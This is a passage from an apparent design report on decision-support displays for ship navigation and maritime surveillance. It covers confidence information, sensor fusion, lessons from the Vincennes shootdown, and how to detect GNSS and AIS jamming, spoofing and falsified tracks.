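These studies differed in several ways, so the reason text may not explain the result. But it is easy to include and gives the officer something to act on. For the ship at 6 miles, a sensible first version would be a band on the radar picture and one line of text: "25% chance of passing within 0.3 miles if neither ship turns. Tracked for 2 minutes." An officer with 18 minutes left can then wait another minute or two for a better estimate. Ranked alternatives seem better suited to vessel types, which can't be drawn on a map. None of these experiments compared all five formats on a collision problem, so designers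 should test them in a simulator before choosing one.

### Two experiments on confidence information

*When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) first reported the students' collision-avoidance experiment, in which confidence figures did not improve compliance or safety. In the later, fuller account, students who saw the figures followed 75% of recommendations to turn, compared with 72% for those who did not. For recommendations in general, the data favour "no difference" by about three to one. For wrong recommendations, which matter most here, the ratio is only about two to one, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

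Across both groups, students followed the aid less often on hard problems (64%) than on easy ones (81%). The researchers had expected the opposite, because people need more help with hard problems. They think the students learned from the feedback after each trial that the aid was less reliable on hard problems. If so, the confidence figures added little to what the students already knew. Officers at sea rarely get such quick feedback, so confidence figures might be more useful to them.

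*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 131 students. On each of 200 missions, students chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. An aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%. Every student did half the missions with little information about the aid's reasoning and half with a lot.

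Confidence information had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or usability ratings. But when the aid was only "somewhat" confident, students who had this information rejected more of its wrong advice and more of its correct advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. They became more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. About half of the labels were "highly" and half "somewhat", so the effects roughly cancelled out.

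The researchers found no sign that a low-confidence label prompted students to study the aid's reasoning and find the mistake, which was the effect they had hoped for. More information about the reasoning helped students overall, mainly by leading them to accept more correct advice. It did not help them reject more wrong advice, with or without the labels.

### When confidence information could help

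Confidence information can help only if it leads the operator to do something different. Suppose an officer regards a pass within 0.3 miles as ten times as bad as an unnecessary turn, and a turn would remove the risk. Turning is then worthwhile when

probability of a close pass > cost of turning / harm of a close pass = 1 / 10

The officer should turn if the probability is 25% but hold course if it is 4%, because the threshold for turning lies between the two. Knowing the probability therefore changes the decision.

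In both experiments, the aid's chance of being right stayed above 50%, so following it was the better choice unless users could spot an error themselves. For the students who chose between two vehicles, even "somewhat confident" meant a 60% chance of being right. A student who always followed the aid would have been right 75% of the time, compared with about 65% for one who followed it only when it was "highly" confident and otherwise chose the other vehicle. The collision-avoidance aid was also right more often than not, even on the hardest problems.

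Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with McGuirl and Sarter's experiment on aircraft icing, in which confidence information did reduce automation bias. The aid in that experiment was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. Rejecting low-confidence advice was therefore a good rule, and some pilots followed it, although this meant they also rejected some advice that was correct.

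Displaying the system's confidence can also help busy operators decide what to check. Alarms with several levels, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", have improved performance in experiments where people also had another task. In the vehicle experiment, students had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision, so they had less need of such guidance. Working conditions on a ship's bridge are more like those in the alarm experiments.

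Marking doubtful recommendations could save officers a lot of checking time. With the aid that was wrong once in 200 recommendations, an officer who checked everything spent over an hour for each error found. If the aid marked a tenth of its recommendations as doubtful, and these included eight of every ten errors, an officer who checked only those would find an error for about every eight minutes of checking. However, the other two errors would carry a high-confidence label, and the students in the vehicle experiment were less likely to reject wrong advice with that label. Before installing such an aid, the buyer should ask how often its high-confidence recommendations are wrong.

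### Confidently wrong on false data

The software calculates its uncertainty from the scatter in the data and the assumed accuracy of the sensors, neither of which depends on whether the data are true. A forger can broadcast AIS positions that lie on a perfectly straight line at a steady speed. Real measurements are rarely this regular, so the software will treat the forged track as unusually good.

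Suppose the ship in the example is sending such messages and is really 0.5 miles east of its reported position, which puts it dead ahead. An aid that relies on AIS might estimate the sideways speed with a standard deviation of 0.1 knots. The same calculation then gives σ = 0.058 miles and a less than 0.1% chance of passing within 0.3 miles. The band on the display shrinks to a thin strip half a mile to port, and the officer sees an almost certain safe pass while the ships are on a collision course. More tracking makes the error worse because each new false report narrows the band.

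A good calibration record does not protect the officer in this case, because the evaluator compiled it from genuine data. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that confidence information becomes a problem when the automation lacks relevant information, because people adjust how much they rely on the automation according to the confidence it displays. High confidence would discourage the officer from looking out of the window, the one check that would reveal the danger.

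International standards cover part of the problem. Under IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, a radar should not use data marked as invalid and should clearly indicate data known to be of poor quality. Forged messages carry no such mark. Under the same standard, designers should also check data against other sensors or plausible limits "as far as is practical", and only these checks have much chance of catching a forgery.

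The display can at least avoid presenting more certainty than the system has. A percentage that depends on AIS alone should include that condition, as in "under 0.1% if its AIS position is true". If a check fails, the aid should remove the percentage and give the reason, for example "No estimate: radar and AIS disagree by 0.5 miles". A wider uncertainty band would be a poor substitute because it would still be centred on the false position.

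## Giving operators access to the sensor data

When an aid withdraws its estimate because radar and AIS disagree by half a mile, the officer has to decide which one to believe. Besides the aid's summary, the officer needs the source and age of each value, the size of the disagreement, the unprocessed radar or camera picture, and the track's history. A system can store all this data but display only a single symbol.

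### What a single symbol leaves out

Sensor fusion commonly combines two position reports by averaging them, with more weight for the sensor that the designer expects to be more accurate. If radar puts a ship at *x*₁ with standard deviation σ₁, and AIS puts it at *x*₂ with standard deviation σ₂, then

fused position = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

fused σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

In the crossing example, ship A's AIS position is 0.4 miles too far south. If the software matches any two reports less than half a mile apart, it will combine this position with the radar echo. If the designer assumes standard deviations of 0.05 miles for radar and 0.01 for AIS, the software gives the AIS report 96% of the weight and places the fused symbol 0.38 miles from the radar echo. The symbol's CPA is then 0.56 miles instead of 0.28, so the aid gives no warning.

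The second formula doesn't include the distance between the two reports, so the software would show an uncertainty of about 0.01 miles whether the reported positions matched exactly or were 0.4 miles apart. A stricter matching limit would keep the reports separate, but it would also show more ships twice whenever a compass is slightly off. With either limit, the officer needs a line such as "A: radar 2 seconds old, AIS 8 seconds old, 0.4 miles apart", and a way to hide the symbol and look at the radar echo.

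The unfused picture also contains things the software has discarded, such as a faint echo that comes and goes too often to form a track. It is full of clutter and takes skill to read, so few officers would want it on screen all the time. A track's history is easier to use. A ship now moving at 2 knots may have drifted all night or may have been doing 14 knots ten minutes ago, and an officer needs a trail or a replay to tell which.

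### Correct data aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight across the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what the crew could have read on their consoles. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly throughout.

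The crew were fighting Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, and headed towards the ship. About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the missiles' impact. Roughly three minutes after the detection, the identification supervisor announced a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another operator then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his advisers used.

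The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airfield, but his equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not change as the aircraft moved. He left the setting near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The combat system never attached the military code to the airliner. If the supervisor's display had shown the distance of the reply beside the distance of the aircraft, he could have seen that the two were probably ten miles or more apart.

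The altitude error is harder to excuse, because the consoles showed the correct altitude. Reports to the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out track data over the internal circuit, began to report that it was descending.

| | What crew members reported or recalled | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
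| Transponder code | Military, linked to F-14s | Civilian only |
| Altitude around the time of firing | About 7,800 feet, descending | About 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |

The large screens could not display altitude in real time, so someone had to select the aircraft and read its altitude on a smaller console display. The captain's air-warfare adviser had one of these displays directly in front of him, but he accepted what the coordinator told him and passed it on. The captain was occupied with the boats and relied on the adviser. The investigators thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he was expecting.

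The large screen in front of the adviser also showed the airway, the corridor assigned to civilian flights, as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. The airliner was between 3 and 4 miles from the centre, well inside the airway, but the captain counted its distance from the centre against it because earlier airliners had kept to the middle.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The investigating officer thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied solely on the ship's data system.

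Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have let the crew check this at a glance. Even then, the crew might not have corrected the "F-14" label. About three minutes before the ship fired its missiles, one crew member jumped up and told the captain that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the label did not change.

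### TADMUS and the evidence against an assessment

The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. In earlier simulator tests, other experienced officers had made the same kinds of errors as the Vincennes crew. They mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later.

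The designers decided that the system should filter the data as little as possible and leave the decision to the officers. Several of its features deal directly with the problems of the Vincennes:

- A side view plots the aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, and replays its path each time an officer selects it.
- An arrow beside the altitude indicates whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending.
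- Each alert carries its age instead of a clock time, because officers want to know how old it is.
- A panel called "basis for assessment" lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, what is unknown, and what the officer has to assume in order to accept it.

Applied to Flight 655, the last of these might have looked like this.

| Assessment: attacking fighter | |
|---|---|
| For | Left an airfield that military aircraft use; closing on the ship; no answer to warnings |
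| Against | Climbing; civilian transponder code; inside a civilian airway |
| Unknown | Type of aircraft; nobody has seen it |
| Assumptions | It carries a weapon that can hit a ship; its civilian code is a disguise |

The assumptions are probably the most useful part because they suggest what to find out next. Morrison and colleagues give the example of sending a friendly aircraft to see whether a suspected attacker is armed. The evidence listed against the assessment is weaker than it looks. Crowe pointed out that a hostile pilot might well choose a civilian code and fly in an airway, so a captain who already believed the aircraft was attacking could have explained both away.

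Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display with eight expert Navy teams in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The scenarios had many aircraft and ships, little time and deliberately ambiguous tracks. With the prototype, the teams needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the prototype about two-thirds of the time.

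These are encouraging results from people who do the job. But the researchers could not separate the effects of the individual panels, so it is unclear how much the list of counter-evidence contributed. The teams also had an extra display in the prototype condition, so some of the gain may have come from having more information in view. Taking more defensive actions against real threats also does not show that teams would be less likely to attack an airliner by mistake.

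Later work suggests that listing counter-evidence may not be enough. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* summarises studies of US Navy air-defence personnel, who typically used between 6 and 13 of 18 possible cues. They began with an idea of what kind of aircraft they were looking at and fitted conflicting data into it. The researchers found no sign that anyone switched to a different idea. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, participants explained the data in a way that fitted their first idea.

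Liebhaber and Feher propose bars that show how strongly each cue raises or lowers the threat rating, with the cue's raw value between the bars. They also include a history of track numbers, which officers had requested. Flight 655 shows why this history is needed. Its track number changed from 4474 to 4131 during the approach. A minute or two before the ship fired its missiles, an operator briefly selected 4474, which by then belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away. The investigators ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships, but a person who remembered the old number could still have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. The proposed display had not yet been tested for usability.

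### When an explanation replaces a check

The reasons checking declines apply equally to sensor data. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission with the help of a fallible aid. They could verify its advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they did. The researchers also varied how much money depended on each decision.

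When more was at stake, participants checked more often and rejected more of the aid's wrong advice, but this increased their workload. Those who saw more information about the aid's reasoning checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. They also stopped taking extra time over high-risk decisions.

Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, because participants spent less effort without losing accuracy. That seems right if the displayed reasoning is based on good data. But reasoning based on a false AIS report can be just as convincing, so reading it does not replace checking the radar. Operators may not check even when the stakes are high. The crew of the Vincennes must have known the stakes, but the adviser, who was short of time, did not look down at his own console.

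One way to make sensor data easier to reach is to put it on the display the decision-maker already uses. In an earlier version of the TADMUS display, an officer could move a cursor over an item and read roughly what a full electronic-warfare report would contain. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison point out in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the officer no longer had to ask another operator for this information.

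### What shore operators need to see

Vessel traffic controllers face a different difficulty, because the useful evidence often predates the alert. On 23 July 2018 the car carrier Makassar Highway ran aground off the Swedish coast after departing from its voyage plan. Traffic controllers noticed it lying still outside their area of responsibility and alerted the rescue centre. An earlier warning about the change of course might have prevented the grounding.

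*Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a concept for providing such warnings. Traffic services monitor only about a tenth of Sweden's coastline, and software would watch the rest. The researchers reviewed 759 reported incidents and kept 40 in which an early warning might have helped, but only four had been investigated thoroughly enough to analyse in detail. They also asked controllers what makes them suspicious. Controllers look at a vessel's course and speed, including whether the speed suits its size and type, and listen for slow or unclear speech on the radio and for crews that fail to repeat back messages.

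Four shore-based operators then tried a mock-up in which researchers controlled a simulated grounding and a simulated collision. A text box on the chart marked each anomaly and suggested a solution. The operators liked the idea but wanted to know how the system had detected the anomaly and what its suggestion was based on. They asked to scroll back to see what had happened before the alert, and to hear the radio traffic. They also wanted 10 to 15 minutes' warning, but the mock-up gave about two.

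The operators' request for more time follows partly from their request for evidence. Two minutes is too short to replay the track, listen to a recording, call the ship and wait for its crew to act. A shore operator may also not know the waters, since the alert could concern a stretch of coast that nobody normally watches. The display would then have to supply local facts, such as the depth and the usual route, that controllers already know in their own area. The trial had four participants and two short scenarios, so it is better evidence of what operators ask for than of what would improve their decisions.

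### One suspicious vessel, from alert to raw evidence

A surveillance watchkeeper usually has to piece together several weak signs. *AI-ARC Baltic Demo* (Svenson, Holst and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for smuggling, combining signs such as unexplained detours and meetings at sea. It defines a meeting as two vessels within 50 metres of each other for at least 15 minutes, away from harbours and the coast. Some of its alerts carry a reliability score from 1 to 5. The researchers replayed one suspected and one confirmed smuggling case. Both involved small boats without AIS, which the smuggling detector could not detect because it used only AIS data. Users said that combining radar with satellite data would add a great deal.

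Suppose a coastguard has such a system, with coastal radar added, and receives the alert "Cargo ship nearly stopped for 17 minutes, 9 miles offshore, off its usual route." The watchkeeper might work through it as follows, though the actions and times are assumptions because Svenson and colleagues did not publish any.

| Check | Actions | Seconds | What the watchkeeper learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the alert | 1 | 5 | The ship left the normal route to its declared port and slowed from 12 knots to 2 |
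| Read source and age | 1 | 5 | Position from AIS, 20 seconds old; coastal radar agrees |
| Replay the last hour | 2 | 30 | A small radar track came out from the coast, disappeared beside the ship and reappeared 17 minutes later |
| View the unfused radar | 2 | 20 | While the small track was missing, the ship's echo was longer than before |
| Point the infrared camera | 3 | 40 | A small boat is heading for the shore; too far away for detail |
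| Play recorded radio calls | 2 | 60 | The ship's crew told another vessel that they had stopped for engine repairs |
| **Total** | **11** | **160** | |

The replay and the raw radar indicate that the two vessels probably met. An operator with only the fused picture would have missed this, because the software had merged the two vessels into one symbol. Given the radio call, the meeting could have been innocent, as the boat might have brought a mechanic. Asking the ship directly would take another minute or so, but it would also warn the crew if they were smuggling, so following the small boat may be better.

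Two minutes and 40 seconds is acceptable for one alert, but the total depends on how many there are. In the statistical detectors of Svenson and colleagues, the threshold fixes ε, the probability that ordinary behaviour triggers an alarm:

false alarms per day = ε × ordinary cases assessed per day

With 10,000 assessments a day and ε = 0.001, the watchkeepers get ten false alarms a day, which take 27 minutes to check in full. With ε = 0.01 they get 100, which take nearly four and a half hours. At that rate most alerts will probably get only the first one or two checks, neither of which reveals the small boat. If the display drew the last hour's trail as soon as the alert opened, with sources and ages beside it, the first three checks might take one action and 15 seconds instead of four actions and 40 seconds.

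A language model could condense all six checks into a paragraph, but the watchkeeper would have to trust that paragraph. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 language-model answers to prompts that included naval encounters. The answers scored reasonably well for plausibility and for proposing clear actions, but averaged only 2.43 out of 5 for making their sources, assumptions and reasoning visible. That last figure is rough because the raters agreed poorly on it. Each statement in a generated summary should link to the track, image or recording behind it.

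### Evidence before the advice, beside it or on request

Showing evidence first gives operators a chance to form their own view. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish status displays, which describe the situation, from command displays, which give instructions without reasons. They cite research in which people understood the state of a system more accurately with status displays. A careful user given a command has to infer the reasons for it. The research is indirect evidence about order because it compares different content, rather than the same content in a different sequence.

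Evidence-first displays can introduce their own bias. Liebhaber and Feher cite studies in which the order of information changed the judgements of Navy and Army air-defence officers, so operators may give too much weight to whatever is listed first. Putting evidence first also adds time to every case, including the many in which the advice is right.

Placing the two side by side avoids that delay, provided the operator can see both at once. In the trial of the digital assistant for traffic controllers, Praetorius and colleagues report that controllers had to turn from the traffic picture to read messages in a text box, and could miss something in the meantime. The controllers suggested attaching each message to the vessel or area it concerned. Similarly, one TADMUS panel shows each planned response as a bar covering the distances at which the response would work, with a pointer marking the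 aircraft's present distance. The officer sees the recommended action and the reason for taking it now in the same place.

Evidence shown only on request takes up the least screen space and is the easiest to ignore. It suits slow checks, such as viewing camera feeds or recordings, which would be a nuisance if they started automatically. As with the transparency layers, disagreements between sensors should appear without a request.

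None of these studies compared all three arrangements on the same task. For surveillance, a sensible compromise is to show what the system observed first and its interpretation second. Any alert tells the watchkeeper that something is wrong before they have examined the evidence. But a watchkeeper who reads "nearly stopped for 17 minutes beside a boat without AIS" can more easily consider that the boat brought a mechanic than one who reads "suspected smuggling". The same applies to a label on a shared screen. If the Vincennes track had read "one military reply, position unconfirmed" instead of "F-14", the crew would at least have known that the identification still needed checking.

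## Detecting jammed, spoofed and falsified inputs

A display can show a label such as "position unconfirmed" only if something on board can detect that the position needs confirming. The four most important faults differ in how they appear on the screen and in which instruments the operator can still rely on.

| Fault | What the operator sees | What stays independent |
|---|---|---|
| Lost satellite signal | A position alarm or a change to dead reckoning; the ship's own AIS may stop sending | Radar, compass, echo sounder, visual bearings |
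| False own-ship position | A normal-looking position that conflicts with the radar coastline or the depth; sometimes a jump or an impossible speed | The same instruments |
| False AIS report from another vessel | A symbol with no radar echo under it, or with the echo somewhere else | Own radar, cameras and eyesight; own GNSS |
| Vessel that stops reporting | An AIS symbol that goes out of date and then disappears | Radar echo and cameras; coastal radar for a shore station |

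Jamming blocks satellite signals and usually leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing makes the receiver report a false position, which is harder to notice because the receiver seems to be working. Both can also affect the ship's own AIS reports.

Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, traced which bridge instruments depend on GNSS. Gyrocompasses and magnetic compasses hardly do, since outside the polar regions a position error of tens of kilometres changes their heading by only about a degree. The satellite compass that some ships carry instead depends on GNSS completely. Radar can track other ships and calculate CPA without GNSS. If the radar uses GNSS to keep land stationary on the display, a false position can make the coastline appear to move, which is a useful warning sign.

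A designer still has to check the particular ship's wiring. According to GPS World's *RIN report*, the Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 300 captains and found GNSS receivers connected to radars, radios, speed logs and ships' clocks. Many of these devices don't need GNSS for their main job, but they may malfunction when GNSS does.

The pattern of disagreement on the screen helps identify the fault. If one AIS symbol lies away from its radar echo, that ship's report is probably wrong. If every AIS symbol and the charted coastline are offset from their radar echoes by the same distance and direction, the position of the officer's own ship is more likely to be wrong. If the AIS symbols match their echoes but the coastline does not, all the ships in the area may have the same position error. Subtracting one ship's position from another's removes this error, so the ships appear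 correctly placed relative to each other but are in the wrong place on the chart.

False AIS reports are mainly a problem for surveillance watchkeepers. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes tracks that looked entirely plausible although no vessel appeared to have been broadcasting them. A bridge officer with radar is better protected, and the collision regulations also emphasise radar over AIS. HFW, a law firm, notes that Rule 7 mentions radar specifically but not AIS, and warns against assumptions based on "scanty information".

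A missing report is the most ambiguous of the four. The crew may have switched AIS off to hide, but the equipment may also have failed, or jamming may have left it without a position to send. Insurers and ports treat gaps in a track as suspicious, which gives smugglers and the crews of sanctioned tankers a reason to keep transmitting, so an unbroken track is poor evidence that a vessel is reporting honestly.

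### How common interference is

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, made the first global measurement of spoofing that affects many ships at once. The Georgia Institute of Technology team used AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025.

The software predicted each ship's next position from its earlier movement. It flagged a report if the position was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or was on land. It counted an episode only when at least 70% of a ship's reports in a 30-minute window were flagged. It then looked for places where many ships had episodes together, which excludes most faulty transmitters and single ships that falsify their own reports.

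This produced 31 persistent hotspots. Thirteen match spoofing documented by other sources, including areas in the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. Nine more lack outside confirmation but show a distinctive pattern across many ships, such as simultaneous jumps along straight lines. The researchers count these 22 as strong evidence of spoofing and the remaining nine as suggestive. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which also requires several vessels to agree, found that harmless data gaps and false jumps back to port can still pass such filters in dense traffic, so some caution about the weaker hotspots is sensible.

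The strict criteria flagged 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7% of the total, in nearly 18,000 episodes with a median length of 40 minutes. These figures are a minimum, and they predate the 2026 war with Iran, which greatly increased interference around the Strait of Hormuz. Crews there sometimes had to steer by eye as early as June 2025, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*.

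The 5 km threshold suits a global survey, but it excludes the errors that are most important for a bridge display to detect. In a few places, the false position is so absurd that any officer would reject it, as when ships off Gaza appeared to be at an inland airport in Jordan. An error of 300 metres beside a shoal is much less obvious, and it would fall below the study's threshold.

### The MSC Antonia and Long Beach

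The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025 and remained aground for more than five weeks. Interference with navigation in the area is well established. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports large jumps in the ship's AIS track, including a position about 80 km inland. gCaptain reports that the day before the grounding, several vessels told UK Maritime Trade Operations, which collects security reports from ships, that interference was affecting their navigation in the Red Sea.

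Raymaker and colleagues add that the source was probably not new. In January 2025, other ships' reported positions had jumped onto the same false line near Port Sudan, at a latitude that matched the MSC Antonia's to the fifth decimal place. On 21 January, this happened to the bulk carrier Charmous and at least 11 other vessels nearby.

It is less certain that the interference caused the grounding. Several analysts think it did, but Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed it, and the shipowners' association BIMCO writes "allegedly". AIS records show the position the receiver calculated, but not whether the officers believed it, what they saw on the radar, or whether something else went wrong. The NTSB could answer such questions about the Royal Majesty because it interviewed the officers,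 but no comparable official report on the MSC Antonia seems to be public.

The Long Beach case, by contrast, had a likely cause and no accident. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe how seven ships approaching the Californian port late on 29 January 2026 radioed the traffic service to report GPS outages. Aircraft and fixed reference stations recorded anomalies within the same hour, so faulty equipment on individual ships cannot explain the outages. The affected area was more than 100 miles across. All the ships reached port safely, on a clear night with good visibility.

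According to the local harbour safety committee's minutes, a GPS test was the likely cause. Haley and Goward agree and identify a military test off Point Mugu, but say the data do not make this certain.

The event affected ships differently. At least seven vessels broadcast position jumps, and one container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots. Another vessel's AIS stopped for almost an hour. A traffic controller would have seen false positions and a missing ship at the same time, probably from a single cause. A display that treated each as a separate alert would have hidden that they began together, which was the most useful fact.

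### A consistency check in numbers

Software can easily reject a reported speed of 100 knots. To catch a small or slowly growing error, it has to compare GNSS with another source, such as a radar fix, which gives the ship's position from the range and bearing of charted objects.

Suppose that GNSS has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the radar fix one of 50 metres, measured across the ship's track. If their errors are independent, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of

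σ = √(10² + 50²) = 51 metres

A common choice is to sound an alarm when the difference exceeds three standard deviations, here 153 metres. If the GNSS position starts to drift by 1 metre per second, the error reaches this limit in about 2.5 minutes, or in about 25 minutes at 0.1 metres per second.

When nothing is wrong, a difference that follows a bell curve still exceeds three standard deviations 0.27% of the time. With one independent check a minute,

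false alarms per day = 1,440 × 0.0027 = 3.9

Moving the limit trades one problem for the other.

| Alarm limit | Time to reach it at 1 m/s | Time to reach it at 0.1 m/s | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 metres (2σ) | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 66 a day |
| 153 metres (3σ) | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 4 a day |
| 204 metres (4σ) | 3.4 minutes | 34 minutes | 1 in 11 days |

The times are approximate because random error can push the difference over the limit early or keep it under the limit for longer. With the middle limit and one check a minute, the slower drift has an even chance of triggering the alarm by minute 17. The false alarm figures depend on how the designer measures the difference. If the alarm uses distance in any direction, and the spread is the same along and across the track, the 153-metre limit gives about 16 false alarms a day instead of four.

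Even four false alarms a day may be enough to make officers ignore the alarm. Requiring two failed checks in a row would cut the rate to about one every three months, but would add at least a minute's delay. That rate assumes each check is independent of the last, which is optimistic because some errors persist from one check to the next. For example, if the chart shows a headland 100 metres from its true position, the radar fix will be wrong by a similar amount every minute until the ship has passed.

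Improving the less accurate source lowers the limit most. Halving the radar error would lower it from 153 to 81 metres, whereas making GNSS ten times as accurate would lower it only to 150. The software can also detect slow drifts sooner by averaging the last ten differences. This lowers the limit to 48 metres, and the slower drift crosses it in about 13 minutes instead of 25, but a misplaced headland would set off this alarm more easily.

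How early the alarm needs to sound depends on how much room the ship has. Bhatti and Humphreys argue that a designer should minimise the chance of the ship leaving its safe margin without an alarm, rather than the average time to detection. A ship that follows a false position goes off course by the size of the error. An error of 150 metres is harmless in mid-ocean but could put a ship outside a 200-metre channel before the alarm sounds. The largest error allowed without an alarm should therefore vary with the room available, and if the sensors cannot support a tight enough limit, the display should warn the operator before the ship enters the channel.

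Far from land there is nothing to take a radar fix on, so the software has to compare GNSS with dead reckoning. This check is weaker because an ordinary current could produce a drift of 0.1 metres per second (0.2 knots). Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that even the best combination of compass, speed log and a model of the ship's motion would not reliably detect a subtle false position before the error became hazardous.

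### Why two receivers are not two witnesses

Most ships carry a second GNSS receiver in case the first one breaks. Suppose both give positions with the same error *e*, plus small random errors *n*₁ and *n*₂. If the true position is *p*, the difference between them is

(*p* + *e* + *n*₁) − (*p* + *e* + *n*₂) = *n*₁ − *n*₂

Subtracting one receiver's position from the other's cancels the shared error *e*. With a standard deviation of 10 metres for each receiver, the three-sigma limit for the difference is 42 metres. Both receivers could be wrong by the same 5 km and the alarm would not sound. Averaging their positions would keep that error and make the result look more precise.

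Using several satellite systems does not fully protect a receiver from interference. In October 2025 the JMIC (2025), a naval information centre for merchant ships, passed on reports of interference around the Gulf and the Red Sea that affected equipment using GPS, Galileo and GLONASS. The affected systems included the electronic chart, radar plotting, AIS and distress radio.

An aid can avoid this error if it records what each source depends on and counts independent groups instead of sources. GPS 1, GPS 2 and AIS would then count as one group, and a radar fix on a lighthouse would add a second. To compile the list of dependencies, an engineer could disconnect the GNSS antenna while the ship is in harbour and note which displays fail, change mode or show no change.

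Radar also has limits as a check on GNSS position. Bhatti and Humphreys note that charted coastlines often match radar echoes poorly even under normal conditions, because of tides, coarse charts and radar errors. Many crews therefore don't use the radar overlay or wouldn't trust it to check their position. An alarm that includes the usual difference, such as "GNSS and radar fix differ by 310 metres; usually under 100", would help them tell an ordinary mismatch from an unusual one.

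### What each layer should do

If the ship loses GNSS in the crossing described earlier, the aid should keep the collision warning but suspend advice that depends on the depth of water. Ship A's CPA can come from radar alone, so the warning is still valid, but the aid can no longer check whether there is enough water for the turn. Switching off everything that uses GNSS would be simpler, but it would also remove the valid warning.

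| Layer | Own position is false | A's AIS report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | "Own position unreliable. Route and depth advice suspended. Give way to A (radar). Check depth before turning." | "AIS for A set aside. Turn 30° to starboard, using radar only." |
| Risk picture | Radar CPAs stay; the planned track disappears from the chart | A's CPA comes from radar, with a wider band |
| Detected objects | "GNSS is 0.3 miles from the radar fix. Still independent: radar, gyrocompass, echo sounder, visual bearings." Every AIS-only track carries a mark. | "A: radar only since 22:14. AIS position 0.4 miles away." |
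| Action control | "Steer by compass heading. Track control uses GNSS." | No change |

The AIS-only tracks need the mark because the display places them relative to the ship's own position. If that position is wrong, a small boat known only from AIS may not be where its symbol is, even when the boat's own report is correct. The last line of the second column matters because, according to Bhatti and Humphreys, an ordinary autopilot holds a compass heading without GNSS, but the system that keeps a ship on a charted track needs it. An officer who leaves that system on will be steering by a position that the display has just marked as unreliable.

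When the signal is lost, the display should widen its position estimate, because the system still has the last good position and roughly how fast the error can grow. If the unknown current is up to half a knot, the position could be about 0.2 miles out after 20 minutes, so the display should draw a circle of that radius around the ship. When the position is false, the display should withdraw the estimate, as it would a close-pass percentage based on false AIS data.

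The same distinction applies to a vessel that stops reporting. If radar is still tracking it, the track should stay on the screen with a note such as "AIS silent for 10 minutes". If no other sensor is tracking it, a ship that was making 12 knots could be anywhere within 2 nautical miles of its last position after 10 minutes. The display should show that area for a while, because if the symbol disappears, the watchkeeper loses a possible reason for suspicion.

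Small warnings in a side panel may not be enough when the ship's own position is in doubt. Shaw (2025), in *WAYPOINT*, observes that the precise position on an electronic chart remains compelling even when mariners suspect an error. Changing the ship's symbol, for instance to a hollow outline, shows the doubt where the officer is already looking. The display could mark the position as doubtful after one failed check and suspend the advice that depends on it after a second in a row. The officer would then see a few brief marks a day but would rarely lose advice because of a false alarm.

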